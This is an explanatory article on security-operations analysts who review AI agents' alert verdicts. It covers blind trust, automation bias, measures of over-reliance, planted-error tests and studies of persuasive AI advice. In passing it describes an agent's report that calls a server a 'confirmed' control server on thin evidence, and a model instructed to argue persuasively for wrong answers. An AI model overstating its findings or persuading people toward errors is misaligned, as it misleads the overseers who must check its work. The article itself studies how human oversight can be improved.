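# Analysts and AI agents: blind trust, disengagement and reskilling

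## The analyst's job before and after AI agents

Analysts turn scattered information into a judgement that somebody else acts on, for example that a login is an attack, a company is overvalued or a troop movement is only an exercise. Many organisations now give part of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools such as log searches to carry out a task in several steps, without a person specifying each one. The agent gathers the material and proposes a conclusion, and the analyst reviews that conclusion instead of reaching one. It is still unclear how well people do this review and what would prepare them for it. The most detailed evidence comes from computer security.

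### One alert, by hand

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Larger companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own or hire one as a service, according to Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. John Hubbard, writing for the security training company SANS, says every SOC collects data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. An alert is a message from a detection tool that something may be an attack. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, and triage means deciding which ones are not.

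SOCs traditionally sort their analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 analysts, the most junior, take alerts from a queue, look up basic context, record what they found, and either close the alert or pass it on. The tier 1 analysts were students at the university SOC described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, where two researchers took entry-level jobs for the study. Tier 2 analysts have access to more of the internal systems, know the network better, and take the cases that tier 1 could not settle. Tier 3 specialists handle major incidents and work such as taking malicious software apart. The division is less strict in practice, because analysts help each other across tiers and rely on a good deal of unwritten knowledge.

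On 19 November 2025, for example, a detection tool at that SOC reported that a university address had exchanged encrypted traffic with an outside server, and that the traffic matched a stored pattern for a backdoor called SteamCleanup. If the match was correct, an attacker was controlling a computer on the university's network.

To find out by hand, a tier 1 analyst starts by looking up the outside server on VirusTotal, a website that collects the verdicts of dozens of antivirus engines. The address in the alert does not identify the machine on the inside, so the analyst next searches the SOC's central log store for the internal address behind the traffic. Internal addresses are reassigned, so the analyst then checks the records of which device held this one at that minute, and gets a device name. Finally, the analyst looks up that name in the directory of registered devices to find the device's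 user. Each lookup needs the result of an earlier one, and each happens in a different system with its own login and query language.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a fourteen-month field study, found that analysts spend much of a shift copying and pasting results between systems and waiting for each one to respond. They spend a small fraction of the time on the judgement that closes the case.

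### The same alert, through an agent

The first Banstola team built an agent to do the copying and pasting. Given the ticket, the language model identifies what information is missing, calls a tool to fetch it, reads the result, and repeats this until it has enough for a report. On the SteamCleanup alert, it pulled the traffic logs and then queried VirusTotal, where 17 of 95 engines flagged the server's domain name and none flagged its numerical address. It found the internal address, the Windows device and the owner, then drafted a report with the evidence attached. According to the draft, the domain was a confirmed control server for the backdoor, the repeated connections looked like malware checking in, and the machine was probably compromised. The draft recommended isolating the machine and blocking the domain.

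The analyst who receives this report has no lookups left to do but still has to decide whether the conclusion follows. That means judging whether 17 detections out of 95 justify the word "confirmed", and whether some ordinary program could have made the repeated connections. The agent never searched for what was running on the machine itself, and a reviewer has to notice that gap without having done the steps that would have made it obvious. Banstola and colleagues present the run as a success, and it may well have been one.

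They also timed eight tickets, handling each one by hand and with the agent. The total was about 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, though the agent was slower on one ticket. The researchers were timing themselves on their own system and saw every ticket twice, so the results suggest that the agent saves time but don't reliably show how much.

Reviewers need some information that is not recorded in any system. In the later field study, SOC analysts ran 108 tickets through a more developed version of the agent. It labelled 40 uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were caused by traffic to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Such traffic looks odd on its own but is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. Banstola and colleagues point out that the analysts knew this, but it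 was not in any database the agent could query.

### Two hundred alerts, five reports

In CSO Online's *8 guiding principles for reskilling the SOC for agentic AI* (2026), Josh Taylor, lead cybersecurity analyst at the security company Fortra, described an agent that triages 200 alerts and presents five for a person to review. Taylor says the analyst moves from inside the process to above it. In a longer version on his site, Security Unlocked, the five summaries are crisp, and each cites a real vulnerability, vendor and fix. Checking that these details exist would not reveal errors in the reasoning, so the reviewer has to spot those errors in a report that reads well.

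The agent has closed the other 195 alerts as harmless, and quite possibly nobody will ever open them. A false alarm among the five takes the reviewer a few minutes, and the reviewer has a fair chance of noticing it. A real attack among the 195 generates no report, so checking the five carefully won't reveal it. It will be found only if somebody samples the closed alerts or its effects become noticeable. The 25 SOC practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed, from 17 organisations, said that as they hand more work to language models, they worry less about false alarms and more about missed attacks. The interviews don't measure how often attacks are missed.

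Analysts did not look at every alert before AI agents arrived. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, writes that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Estimates of the number of alerts vary widely. VentureBeat puts the average enterprise at 10,000 a day and Fuchs at more than 3,000, while a survey for Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* found a median of roughly 100 and a mean close to 1,000, because a few very large organisations pull the average up. By the survey's figures, a team that handles 200 alerts a day is somewhat busier than most. An agent that reads all of them may well miss fewer attacks than a tired team that reads half. But the team knows that nobody checked the alerts it left unopened, while any alert the agent closes is recorded as harmless.

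### How much the agent may do alone

What the analyst has to review depends on how much the organisation lets the system do. The most limited systems are chat assistants, which only answer the questions an analyst types. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months, from May 2023 to March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or to the SOC's own systems. In 31% of the queries, analysts asked for help with commands, typically by pasting in a line from a log and asking what it does. Another 22% were requests to write or polish text, and 11% concerned scripts and search patterns. Exchanges were mostly short, and use was very uneven. One analyst sent around 600 of the queries, while 34 of the 45 used the tool only lightly.

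Singh and colleagues concluded that analysts used the model as an aid to understanding and made the decisions themselves. This is good news about chat assistants, but it applies poorly to agents, because the model in the study could not see the alerts and so could not judge them in the analysts' place. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers categorised the analysts' questions but did not track what they did with the answers.

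At the next level up, a person must approve the agent's verdict. The system in the later Banstola study worked this way. It could retrieve a ticket or search a log but could not change anything, so a run that went wrong could waste an investigation but do no other damage. The analyst chose whether to use the agent's draft, and the closing report went out under the analyst's name.

Further along the range, agents act and people supervise by exception, seeing only what the agent passes up and what later goes wrong. In the last stage of Microsoft's plan for SOCs, agents isolate compromised devices and triage the suspicious emails that employees report, and analysts become supervisors. According to *SOC Automation for MSSPs*, a guide from the vendor Torq, leading platforms resolve over 90% of tier 1 alerts without human involvement. The analyst in Taylor's example approves five verdicts and supervises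 195 by exception, perhaps without thinking of it as supervision. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, divides the range more finely, into assistants, auto-pilots, companions and operators, and adds the oversight of agents to its list of 29 SOC functions as a thirtieth.

By late 2026, an agent can take a routine alert from ticket to finished report without help, even on a model small enough to run on one machine inside the SOC. Commercial systems also carry out parts of the response, and some large companies have already handed most tier 1 and 2 work to agents. *75 Percent Of SOC Roles Could Become ‘Almost Entirely Agentic’* (Alspach, 2026) takes its title from a forecast by the chief executive of Arctic Wolf, which sells such systems and expects people to keep making the key decisions.

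### Adoption ahead of preparation

Organisations have adopted AI tools faster than they have worked out how to use them. SANS (2026) reports from its annual survey that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In the other 43%, analysts use the tools on their own initiative. According to Crowley's *How to Implement an AI Security Operations Center*, that share was 40% a year earlier, so informal use has held steady or grown slightly while the technology has become far more capable. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, describes the resulting risk as "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

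The survey had 444 respondents and counted all AI and machine-learning tools, including types that SOCs used long before language models, so 79% is not the share of SOCs where people review an agent's verdicts. A SOC can also define a workflow without training anyone to follow it, or train its people well without writing the workflow down. SANS sells courses to security staff, which gives it an interest in finding them underprepared. Still, a SOC that has not decided when analysts should use a tool has probably not decided how they should check it either. Zorz (2026) reports in *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* that many analysts expect the change to make entry-level jobs, where people have learned the trade, harder to get.

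Other analysts face a similar change. An intelligence analyst collects reports, weighs them against each other and drafts an assessment. A financial analyst pulls figures from company filings and uses them to build a forecast, and a data analyst writes database queries and explains the results. In each case an agent can do the collecting and a first draft, which leaves a person to judge whether the material supports the conclusion. The fields differ in how soon a mistake comes to light. A bad earnings forecast becomes obvious within months, but a faulty query can produce a believable chart that nobody questions, and analysts may never learn whether an intelligence assessment was right. A wrongly closed security alert can also go unnoticed.

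### Trust, reliance and reskilling

In this field, trust is an attitude, the belief that the agent will get things right, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on what it produces. People often confuse the two, but an analyst with a full queue may approve the verdicts of an agent they distrust, and another may think highly of the agent and still check its work. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports that trust in the technology is still lacking even as it becomes a mainstay. Such doubts are not necessarily a safeguard against careless approval, because they do not show that anybody is checking the output.

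Reskilling means training existing staff for a job whose content has changed, which takes more than showing them how to operate a new tool. In the SteamCleanup case, for example, an analyst can learn in an afternoon how to load a ticket into the agent and read the report, but still have no practice in asking what the agent failed to look up. Taylor similarly calls the reskilling problem more cognitive than technical.

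Managers and researchers fear that analysts who become reviewers without preparation will approve whatever the agent concludes, including mistakes that a reasonable check would have caught. They also fear that these analysts will disengage, whether by letting their attention drift, losing interest in the work or refusing to take part in it. Neither outcome is inevitable, and either could also happen to well-trained people if the workload is heavy enough or the tool makes checking hard.

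## What blind trust is and how it can be measured

An analyst can approve nearly everything an agent proposes and still be reviewing it well. If an agent is right 199 times in 200, a good reviewer will approve about 199 of every 200 verdicts, and their ticket records will look almost identical to those of a reviewer who approves all 200 without reading them. A useful definition of blind trust has to distinguish between these two reviewers. Most of the terms for this come from studies of pilots and other people who supervise automatic equipment, and security researchers later borrowed them.

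### Over-reliance, automation bias and complacency

Over-reliance means accepting wrong AI outputs that a reasonable check would have caught. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that this is usually unintentional. They also count it as over-reliance when people hand over work that a person should have kept. In a SOC, an analyst over-relies by approving a false verdict, and a manager can over-rely by letting an agent close a class of alerts before anyone has tested it on them.

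Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse*, called over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. Misuse occurs when an analyst closes an alert because the agent called it harmless, although the attached log shows the same account logging in from two continents within an hour. Disuse occurs when an analyst whom the agent once misled redoes every lookup by hand for a type of alert on which the agent has an excellent record, while other alerts wait. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without thinking about what remains for the person to do.

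Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. An analyst can have this bias for months without approving anything wrong if the agent makes no mistakes in that time. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed the errors it leads to in a simulated flight task, where some participants had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to announce, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

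Suppose an agent in a SOC reports one infected laptop, while the traffic log on the analyst's screen lists a second machine that contacted the same server. An analyst who deals only with the laptop makes an error of omission. Or suppose the agent recommends isolating a server because it sends large amounts of data abroad every night. If the analyst has seen in the maintenance calendar that a backup is scheduled for that hour and isolates the server anyway, that is an error of commission.

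An omission counts as the analyst's error only if the analyst could have accessed the missing information. In Taylor's example, if one of the 195 closed alerts was an attack, whoever decided that nobody would sample them is responsible for missing it.

Complacency is a failure to check the underlying data often enough, whereas automation bias shows in the analyst's decisions. An analyst who has stopped opening logs is complacent even in a month when every verdict happens to be right. An analyst who carefully reads a log that contradicts the agent, and still sides with the agent, is biased without being complacent. In practice the two are hard to separate. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that they overlap and that attention plays a central part in each.

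Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday, of the University of Tulsa, did much to bring these terms into security operations. *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024) describes automation bias as over-reliance on automated systems despite contradictory information. In their 2024 review of 48 articles, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, they group complacency, misuse and disuse under automation bias and note that earlier reviews of SOC automation had not discussed bias, complacency or trust. In a companion review, *Humans and Automation*, they set calibrated trust as the goal, meaning that analysts make full use of tools that perform well and are wary of inconsistent ones.

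The phrase "despite the presence of contradictory information" suits a cockpit, where the other instruments are always in view, better than it suits an AI agent, which chooses what goes into its report. In the SteamCleanup case, the agent never checked what was running on the suspect machine, so nothing in the report could have contradicted its conclusion on that point. An analyst who approved the report would have ignored no evidence and so, under this definition, shown no automation bias. A definition of blind trust therefore has to cover evidence that the reviewer never looked for.

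### Three analysts and one correct verdict

Blind trust is over-reliance in which the analyst doesn't check the agent's work and has no measured record of the agent's performance that would justify skipping the check. An invented example shows why the definition needs both conditions. An agent reports that fifteen failed logins on an employee's account are harmless because she changed her password that morning and her phone kept trying the old one. The verdict is correct and goes to three analysts.

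Dana opens the login records, sees that every attempt came from the employee's own phone, and approves. Luis approves without opening anything. He knows that his team rechecked 1,000 of the agent's verdicts on failed-login alerts last quarter and found none wrong. Kim approves because the report looks fine.

The ticket system now holds three identical entries, each showing a correct verdict and an approval, but only Kim shows blind trust. Strictly speaking, Kim has not over-relied yet, since the agent was right, but Kim would have approved a wrong verdict in the same way. Blind trust is a way of reviewing, and it does no visible harm until the agent makes a mistake.

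Kim read the report but did not check it. A check, as the term is used here, means comparing the verdict with something the agent did not write, such as the login records. Someone who only reads a report can notice that it contradicts itself, but will miss errors in a coherent one, and language models write coherently whether or not they are right.

Luis's position is also weaker than it looks. A thousand good verdicts on failed logins are no evidence about malware alerts, and they may stop being evidence about failed logins when the vendor replaces the agent's underlying model. The record also has to come from rechecking the agent's verdicts. Without rechecks, a wrongly closed alert usually leaves no trace, so a poor agent would seem to an analyst about as reliable as a good one.

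### When a check is worth making

Nobody can check everything, so it helps to work out when skipping is reasonable. Let p be the chance that the verdict is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss if a wrong verdict goes through, and c the cost of checking. An analyst who approves unchecked accepts an average loss of p × L. An analyst who checks pays c every time and still suffers the loss when the verdict is wrong and the check fails to show it, which comes to c + p × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking is the cheaper course when

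p × d × L > c

In a hypothetical case, the agent wrongly closes one alert in 2,000, a missed attack costs $200,000, and a check takes $15 of an analyst's time. Each unchecked approval then carries an average loss of $100. The analyst should check if doing so reveals 60% of errors, which saves an average of $60, but not if it reveals only 10%, which saves $10. Checking breaks even when it reveals 15% of errors (d = 0.15).

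The second result is troubling because an analyst who is poor at recognising the agent's errors, perhaps for lack of practice, is right not to spend time looking for them, yet the average loss of $100 per verdict remains. An approval step staffed by such analysts costs money and protects almost nobody. Requiring them to check more would make things slightly worse unless the checks improved.

Suppose that missing a real attack behind a failed-login alert costs $5,000, because other defences usually stop it soon afterwards. With d = 0.6 and c = $15, a check pays only if the agent is wrong more than 1 time in 200. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if n trials produce no errors, the true error rate is very probably below 3/n. Assuming the 1,000 clean rechecks by Luis's team missed nothing, the agent's error rate is therefore very probably below about 1 in 330, so Luis can justify skipping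 the check.

The same record would not justify his skipping checks on alerts that could cost $200,000. The break-even error rate for those alerts is 1 in 8,000, and he would need about 24,000 rechecked verdicts without an error to be equally confident that the actual rate is lower. A SOC that handles 200 alerts a day would have to recheck every one for four months to collect that many. A track record can therefore justify skipping checks on frequent alerts where errors cost little long before it can do so on alerts where errors are expensive.

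The formula assumes that catching an error prevents the whole loss and that a check never leads anyone to overturn a correct verdict. It also leaves out what analysts learn from checking, although without some rechecking p is only a guess. Ideally, p should be the chance of error on the specific alert, which may be far from the average. Tilbury and Flowerday's review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, lists among the requirements for SOC tools that they disclose their reliability over time and, separately, their confidence in each recommendation. Confidence per alert would be very useful if it were accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models do not express their uncertainty reliably, so a SOC would have to test the stated confidence against known outcomes before using it to decide which checks to skip.

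They also expect better models to make the problem harder in one respect, because the models will make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones will be more convincing. In the formula, p and d both fall, which weakens the case for checking each verdict even though a missed attack does as much damage as before.

### Measuring reliance from decisions

The basic measure of blind trust is a two-by-two table that sorts each of the agent's verdicts by whether it was right and whether the analyst accepted it. The counts here are invented and cover 200 verdicts, ten of them wrong.

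| | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 185 (appropriate reliance) | 5 (under-reliance) |
| Agent wrong | 6 (over-reliance) | 4 (error caught) |

The analyst rejected nine of the 200 verdicts, an override rate of 4.5%. Five of those rejections were mistakes, and the analyst accepted six of the agent's ten errors. A manager who saw only the override rate and the agent's 5% error rate might think the review was working well. If each rejection reversed the verdict, 189 final decisions were right, one fewer than without review. The review may still be worthwhile, because stopping four attacks may matter far more than avoiding five needless investigations. But a manager can't judge how much the analyst over-relies on the agent from either the override rate or overall accuracy.

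Filling in the table requires knowing when the agent was wrong. Experimenters in a laboratory know this because they wrote the cases, but staff in a working SOC know it only for cases that somebody investigated again.

Override rates and review times are tempting measures because they require no such knowledge. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, recorded both while people triaged simulated alerts with an AI tool that sometimes gave misleading advice. Some participants decided faster and faster, overrode the tool less often, and described their later decisions as "obvious". Others received a bad recommendation early and kept verifying and overriding the tool's advice for the rest of the session, even after the tool had become accurate. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the experiment seems to have produced both misuse and disuse.

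Faster decisions and fewer overrides could also mean that participants were learning the task. The acceptance rate for misleading alerts would distinguish learning from over-reliance, but the published results describe the trend over the whole sequence of alerts. Some participants were not SOC analysts, and the description of the group omits its size. Malamas and Koutras also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison between people who encountered an early error and people who did not.

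Review time is also hard to interpret outside the laboratory. An expert may need only twenty seconds to see that a report is sound, and a report can stay open for ten minutes while its reader is away. Logging whether the analyst opened the underlying records is better, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking this kind of verification, but an analyst can open a record without understanding it.

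Simple acceptance rates have another flaw, which is that they count an analyst who independently agrees with the agent as relying on it. Laboratory researchers get round this by asking for the person's own answer first. The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people then abandon that answer for the AI's. If an analyst disagrees with the agent on 12 alerts and changes sides on nine, the switch fraction among those disagreements is 75%. The weight of advice does the same for numerical estimates:

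weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An analyst first puts the chance of an attack at 20%, sees that the agent puts it at 80%, and settles on 65%. The analyst has moved 45 of a possible 60 points toward the agent's estimate, which gives a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the agent, and a weight of 1 means the analyst fully adopted its estimate.

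Neither number is good or bad in itself, since it is sensible to switch to a better answer. Both also require a first answer, which an analyst reviewing an agent's report never gives. A SOC could ask for one, but the analyst would then have to investigate before reading the report, which would lose much of the time saved.

These measures were developed for systems that returned a label or a number. An agent returns an argument, and an analyst can accept only part of it, such as agreeing that the traffic is suspicious but deleting the word "confirmed". Ibrahim and colleagues suggest scoring each component separately and measuring how much of the AI's text remains in the final version. In a SOC, that would mean comparing the agent's draft with the report the analyst files. An unedited draft is still ambiguous, because it may have been excellent or nobody may have read it.

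### Planted errors

If an agent gets one verdict in 2,000 wrong, an analyst who reviews five reports a day will encounter a real error about once every 400 working days. That is too rare to judge how well the analyst catches errors, so some errors have to be planted. A planted error is a known mistake put in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches it. For example, a team lead might take a case that the team has already solved, change the report so that it names the wrong machine or omits a log search, and mix it in with the real reports. Some safeguard must stop the altered verdict from taking effect if the analyst approves it.

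An analyst who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70%, but with so small a sample the 95% interval (Wilson's method) runs from about 48% to 85%. The analyst may be missing half of all such errors or only one in seven. A colleague who catches 17 has an interval from about 64% to 95%, so these results are not good grounds for ranking one above the other. Narrowing the margin to ten points either way takes about 80 planted errors. If one report in 50 contains a planted error and each analyst reviews five reports a day, delivering even 20 to each analyst takes 200 working days. Pooling the results gives a usable figure for a team much sooner than for any one analyst.

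A catch rate combines the share of reports an analyst checks with the share of errors they recognise in those reports. An analyst who checks every report and recognises 70% of the errors scores 70%, as does one who checks only 70% of the reports and recognises every error in them. The first analyst has a low d in the formula above, and the second skips checks that would have been worth making. Only a record of which reports each analyst opened can distinguish the two, so it is worth collecting alongside the test.

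The test also needs plenty of correct reports, because an analyst who rejects everything would catch all 20 wrong ones. With enough correct and wrong reports, a team can plot how often analysts accept the agent's output against how often it is correct, which Ibrahim and colleagues call a calibration curve. The curve rises when trust is calibrated. It is flat if analysts accept 97% of verdicts both on alerts where the agent is nearly always right and on alerts where it is often wrong.

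Planted errors are limited to the mistakes people think of. It is easy to insert a wrong address but much harder to write a plausible chain of reasoning that leaves out the one search that mattered, which is probably closer to what a good agent gets wrong. Analysts who know a test is under way may also look harder than usual, so the result is best read as what they can catch when somewhat alert.

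These measurements involve watching people work, including which records they open and for how many seconds. Staff may reasonably see this as surveillance, particularly if the numbers reach their performance reviews. Analysts given a target for overrides will override some correct verdicts to meet it, and those given a minimum review time will leave reports open on a second screen. Analysts who fear planted errors may warn each other when they spot one. A SOC can limit these problems by telling people in advance that it plants errors and by reporting results for the team. If it disciplines people based on 20 trials, it will be acting partly on chance.

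### Surveys, incident counts and the 47% figure

Surveying analysts is easier than testing them, but it mostly measures attitudes. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports a survey of 720 analysts, who mostly preferred tasks to be either entirely human or fully automated, with little interest in anything in between. Reviewing an agent's verdicts falls in between, so the result may mean that many analysts dislike the job they are getting, but it doesn't establish how carefully they do it.

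Incident reports record behaviour, at least after something has gone wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had three language models label those in which people relied on an AI system without adequate verification. The number of such cases per year rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI use spread, and they were consistently present among all incidents. The database can contain only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it may miss a wrongly closed alert. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that empirical evidence of over-reliance on language models is thin, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures. That is a fair reason to build better measures, but it doesn't make future evidence more likely to support their view.

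*Human Factors in AI-Driven Cybersecurity*, a 2025 study in the journal Digital Threats, reports a 47% rate of automation bias among security analysts. The researchers interviewed 19 professionals, and nine out of 19 is 47%, so the figure appears to be the share of interviewees whom they judged to over-rely on AI alerts, including inaccurate ones. The study's 37% figure for confirmation bias, a preference for findings that match what one already believes, likewise fits seven out of 19.

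The 47% figure means that interviews suggested a tendency in nine of 19 people. Interviews cannot measure how often analysts accept AI alerts or let wrong ones through, so the figure is not the chance that an analyst will approve a wrong verdict. Even if the 19 were a random sample of the profession, the true proportion of analysts with this tendency could be from about 27% to 68%.

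## Why analysts stop checking an agent's work

Checking an agent's report takes effort every time, and if the agent is good, the checks rarely find a mistake. Analysts can come to trust the agent blindly without ever deciding to. Several pressures contribute to this, and most would affect a conscientious person too.

### Errors that never come to light

People normally learn how far to rely on a tool by seeing it fail, but analysts get few chances to see an agent fail. If 2 of the 200 daily alerts in Taylor's example are real attacks, and the agent wrongly closes 5% of real attacks, it misses one every ten days on average.

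Suppose also that the analyst rechecks a random 20 of the 195 closed alerts each day and recognises a missed attack 60% of the time. The expected number of discoveries is

0.1 × (20 ÷ 195) × 0.6 ≈ 0.006 per day

or one about every 160 days. By then the analyst has rechecked more than 3,000 alerts and the agent has missed about 16 attacks. Few SOCs could keep up even this much rechecking. At 13 minutes each, the average for the tickets that Banstola and colleagues worked by hand, 20 rechecks would take more than four hours a day.

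An analyst who discovers a missed attack only once every 160 days learns very little about how reliable the agent is. By chance alone, about one analyst in five would find none in a working year of 250 days. If the agent missed twice as many attacks, an analyst would find about three a year instead of one or two, and few people would notice the difference. Learning when to doubt the agent is even harder, because an analyst needs to see several errors of the same kind to recognize what they have in common.

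The mistakes analysts do see are false alarms. About three of the five alerts the agent escalates each day are harmless, and the analyst usually finds that out within minutes. At that rate, an analyst sees some 500 false alarms for every attack the agent misses, and could reasonably conclude that the agent's main fault is being too cautious.

A company may also discover a missed attack when the attacker does visible damage, such as encrypting its files. That may happen weeks later, and people other than the analyst will probably handle it. The analyst learns nothing about the agent from the attack unless somebody traces it back to the closed alert and tells the analyst.

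### Advice from assistants that were always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what people learn about an assistant with and without feedback. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and stated how confident they were. The questions were hard enough that people did no better than chance.

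Each participant then discussed five of the questions in a text chat with an adviser, which in the first three experiments was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four chats, that answer was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth chat, the model argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded who switched answers.

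Participants saw the correct answer after every chat in the first experiment but not in the second. Because the two experiments ran at different times, the third randomly assigned participants to see the answers or not. It also set a harder test by making the fifth question the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and having the model argue for the wrong answer. The table shows how many participants switched to the assistant's answer in the fifth chat.

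| Participants | Saw the correct answers? | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, unsure of their fifth answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students, unsure of their fifth answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 97 students, confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

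When people got feedback, an assistant with a bad record lost much of its influence, but without feedback, one that had been wrong four times out of four was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. The difference feedback made was statistically significant. The ten-point gap in the last row was not, though with about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the assistant's record.

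Feedback did not eliminate over-reliance, though. In the first experiment, 61% of participants still switched to the answer of an assistant they had just seen proved wrong four times. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure of their own answers, and the researchers estimated that share at about 40%.

Participants without feedback did resist some of the errors. In the first four chats of the second experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they gave way 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. They also rated the always-right assistant as mistaken less often. Yet in the fifth chat they followed both assistants equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. Similarly, an analyst who corrects one bad report may treat it as a single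 slip and read the next one no more carefully.

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. The researchers recruited 263 decision-makers online, all of whom saw the correct answers. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first chat, 83% deferred to the model and 50% to a person. In the fifth chat, 90% deferred to a model that had been right every time and 55% to one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, so a good record made little difference.

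The researchers found that trust in a language model starts high and falls when people see it fail. They had expected people to be wary at first and to defer to the model only once it had performed well. If analysts also trust the model from the start, a SOC that waits for complacency to build up before testing for over-reliance will test too late.

Analysts differ from these participants in ways that could make them either less or more likely to give way to an AI. The participants had a few short chats in one session, earned nothing extra for being right, and could not look anything up, whereas an analyst can open the logs. The model was also instructed to persuade them, unlike an agent that writes up alerts. On the other hand, the participants had already worked out their own answers, while an analyst who reads the agent's report first may have none to defend. In all four experiments, people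 gave way more readily the less sure they were.

Knowing a subject may not be enough to protect someone from being persuaded. In the first three experiments, participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no harder to persuade about it. Those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. But only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about experienced specialists.

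### First impressions of an agent

Malamas and Koutras studied simulated alert triage, which is much closer to SOC work. They found that early errors led to lasting distrust, while a run of correct recommendations early on often led to near-automatic acceptance. Trust changed abruptly after a striking event, usually an early one, and then settled, rather than adjusting step by step to the tool's performance. After that, a serious failure was more likely to change it than a gradual improvement was.

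If this holds in real SOCs, a good agent will nearly always make the first impression that leads to over-reliance. An agent that gets one verdict in 2,000 wrong has about a 95% chance of getting its first hundred right. A badly connected agent may make the opposite impression. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues about a language model that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft and the model had no information about the backup schedule. Analysts who first use an agent in that state may keep redoing its work even after the problem is fixed.

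The evidence for these lasting effects is thin. The study reports no sample size or statistical tests, so readers cannot tell how many people followed each pattern or whether chance could explain the difference. The participants were not analysts, and the simulation had no ticket queue, colleagues or consequences for a missed attack. The findings do match those of Jones and colleagues in that visible errors influenced people more than successes did, so the lasting effects are a reasonable hypothesis about SOCs, though not an established fact.

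### Explanations that sound right

An agent's report includes reasons, which persuade people even when the reasons are wrong. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, another 217 participants got only a one-line message that named an answer as correct. Of these, 17% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the model.

Wording matters too. Malamas and Koutras found that participants, even those who had earlier been sceptical, accepted recommendations in definite language more often than hedged ones. Some mentioned the tool's tone when they justified a decision. Participants also began accepting recommendations automatically sooner when the tool sounded confident most of the time. An analyst who reads "confirmed control server" may therefore check less than one who reads "possible control server", even though the evidence is the same.

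*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that length has a similar effect. In an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, longer explanations made people more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reader feels that a check has taken place, but the chance of revealing an error (d in the earlier formula for when to check) has not risen.

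Koch also describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement moved toward the confidence the AI expressed, and stayed there after the AI was removed. An analyst who has read fifty confident reports may feel surer of their own grasp of the network without having learned much about it. Neither experiment involved security analysts. Explanations also do not always mislead. Koch cites work by von Zahn and colleagues in which explanations helped people judge when to hand over a decision, by showing them where the model's reasoning differed from theirs.

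### What SOC staff blame

Thurner and colleagues asked 25 practitioners to rate the likelihood and impact of five risks: over-reliance, invented information, biased output, performance that degrades over time, and leaks of sensitive data. Over-reliance ranked as the most serious in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through.

The researchers chose the five risks, so the ranking cannot show that over-reliance is the greatest danger overall. For instance, they left out deliberate attacks on the models, which many interviewees raised without prompting.

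Most interviewees attributed over-reliance more to people than to technology, and a few admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Thurner and colleagues identified seven human factors behind over-reliance from these accounts.

| Factor | How it leads to unchecked approval |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about a subject defer to the model more than senior colleagues do |
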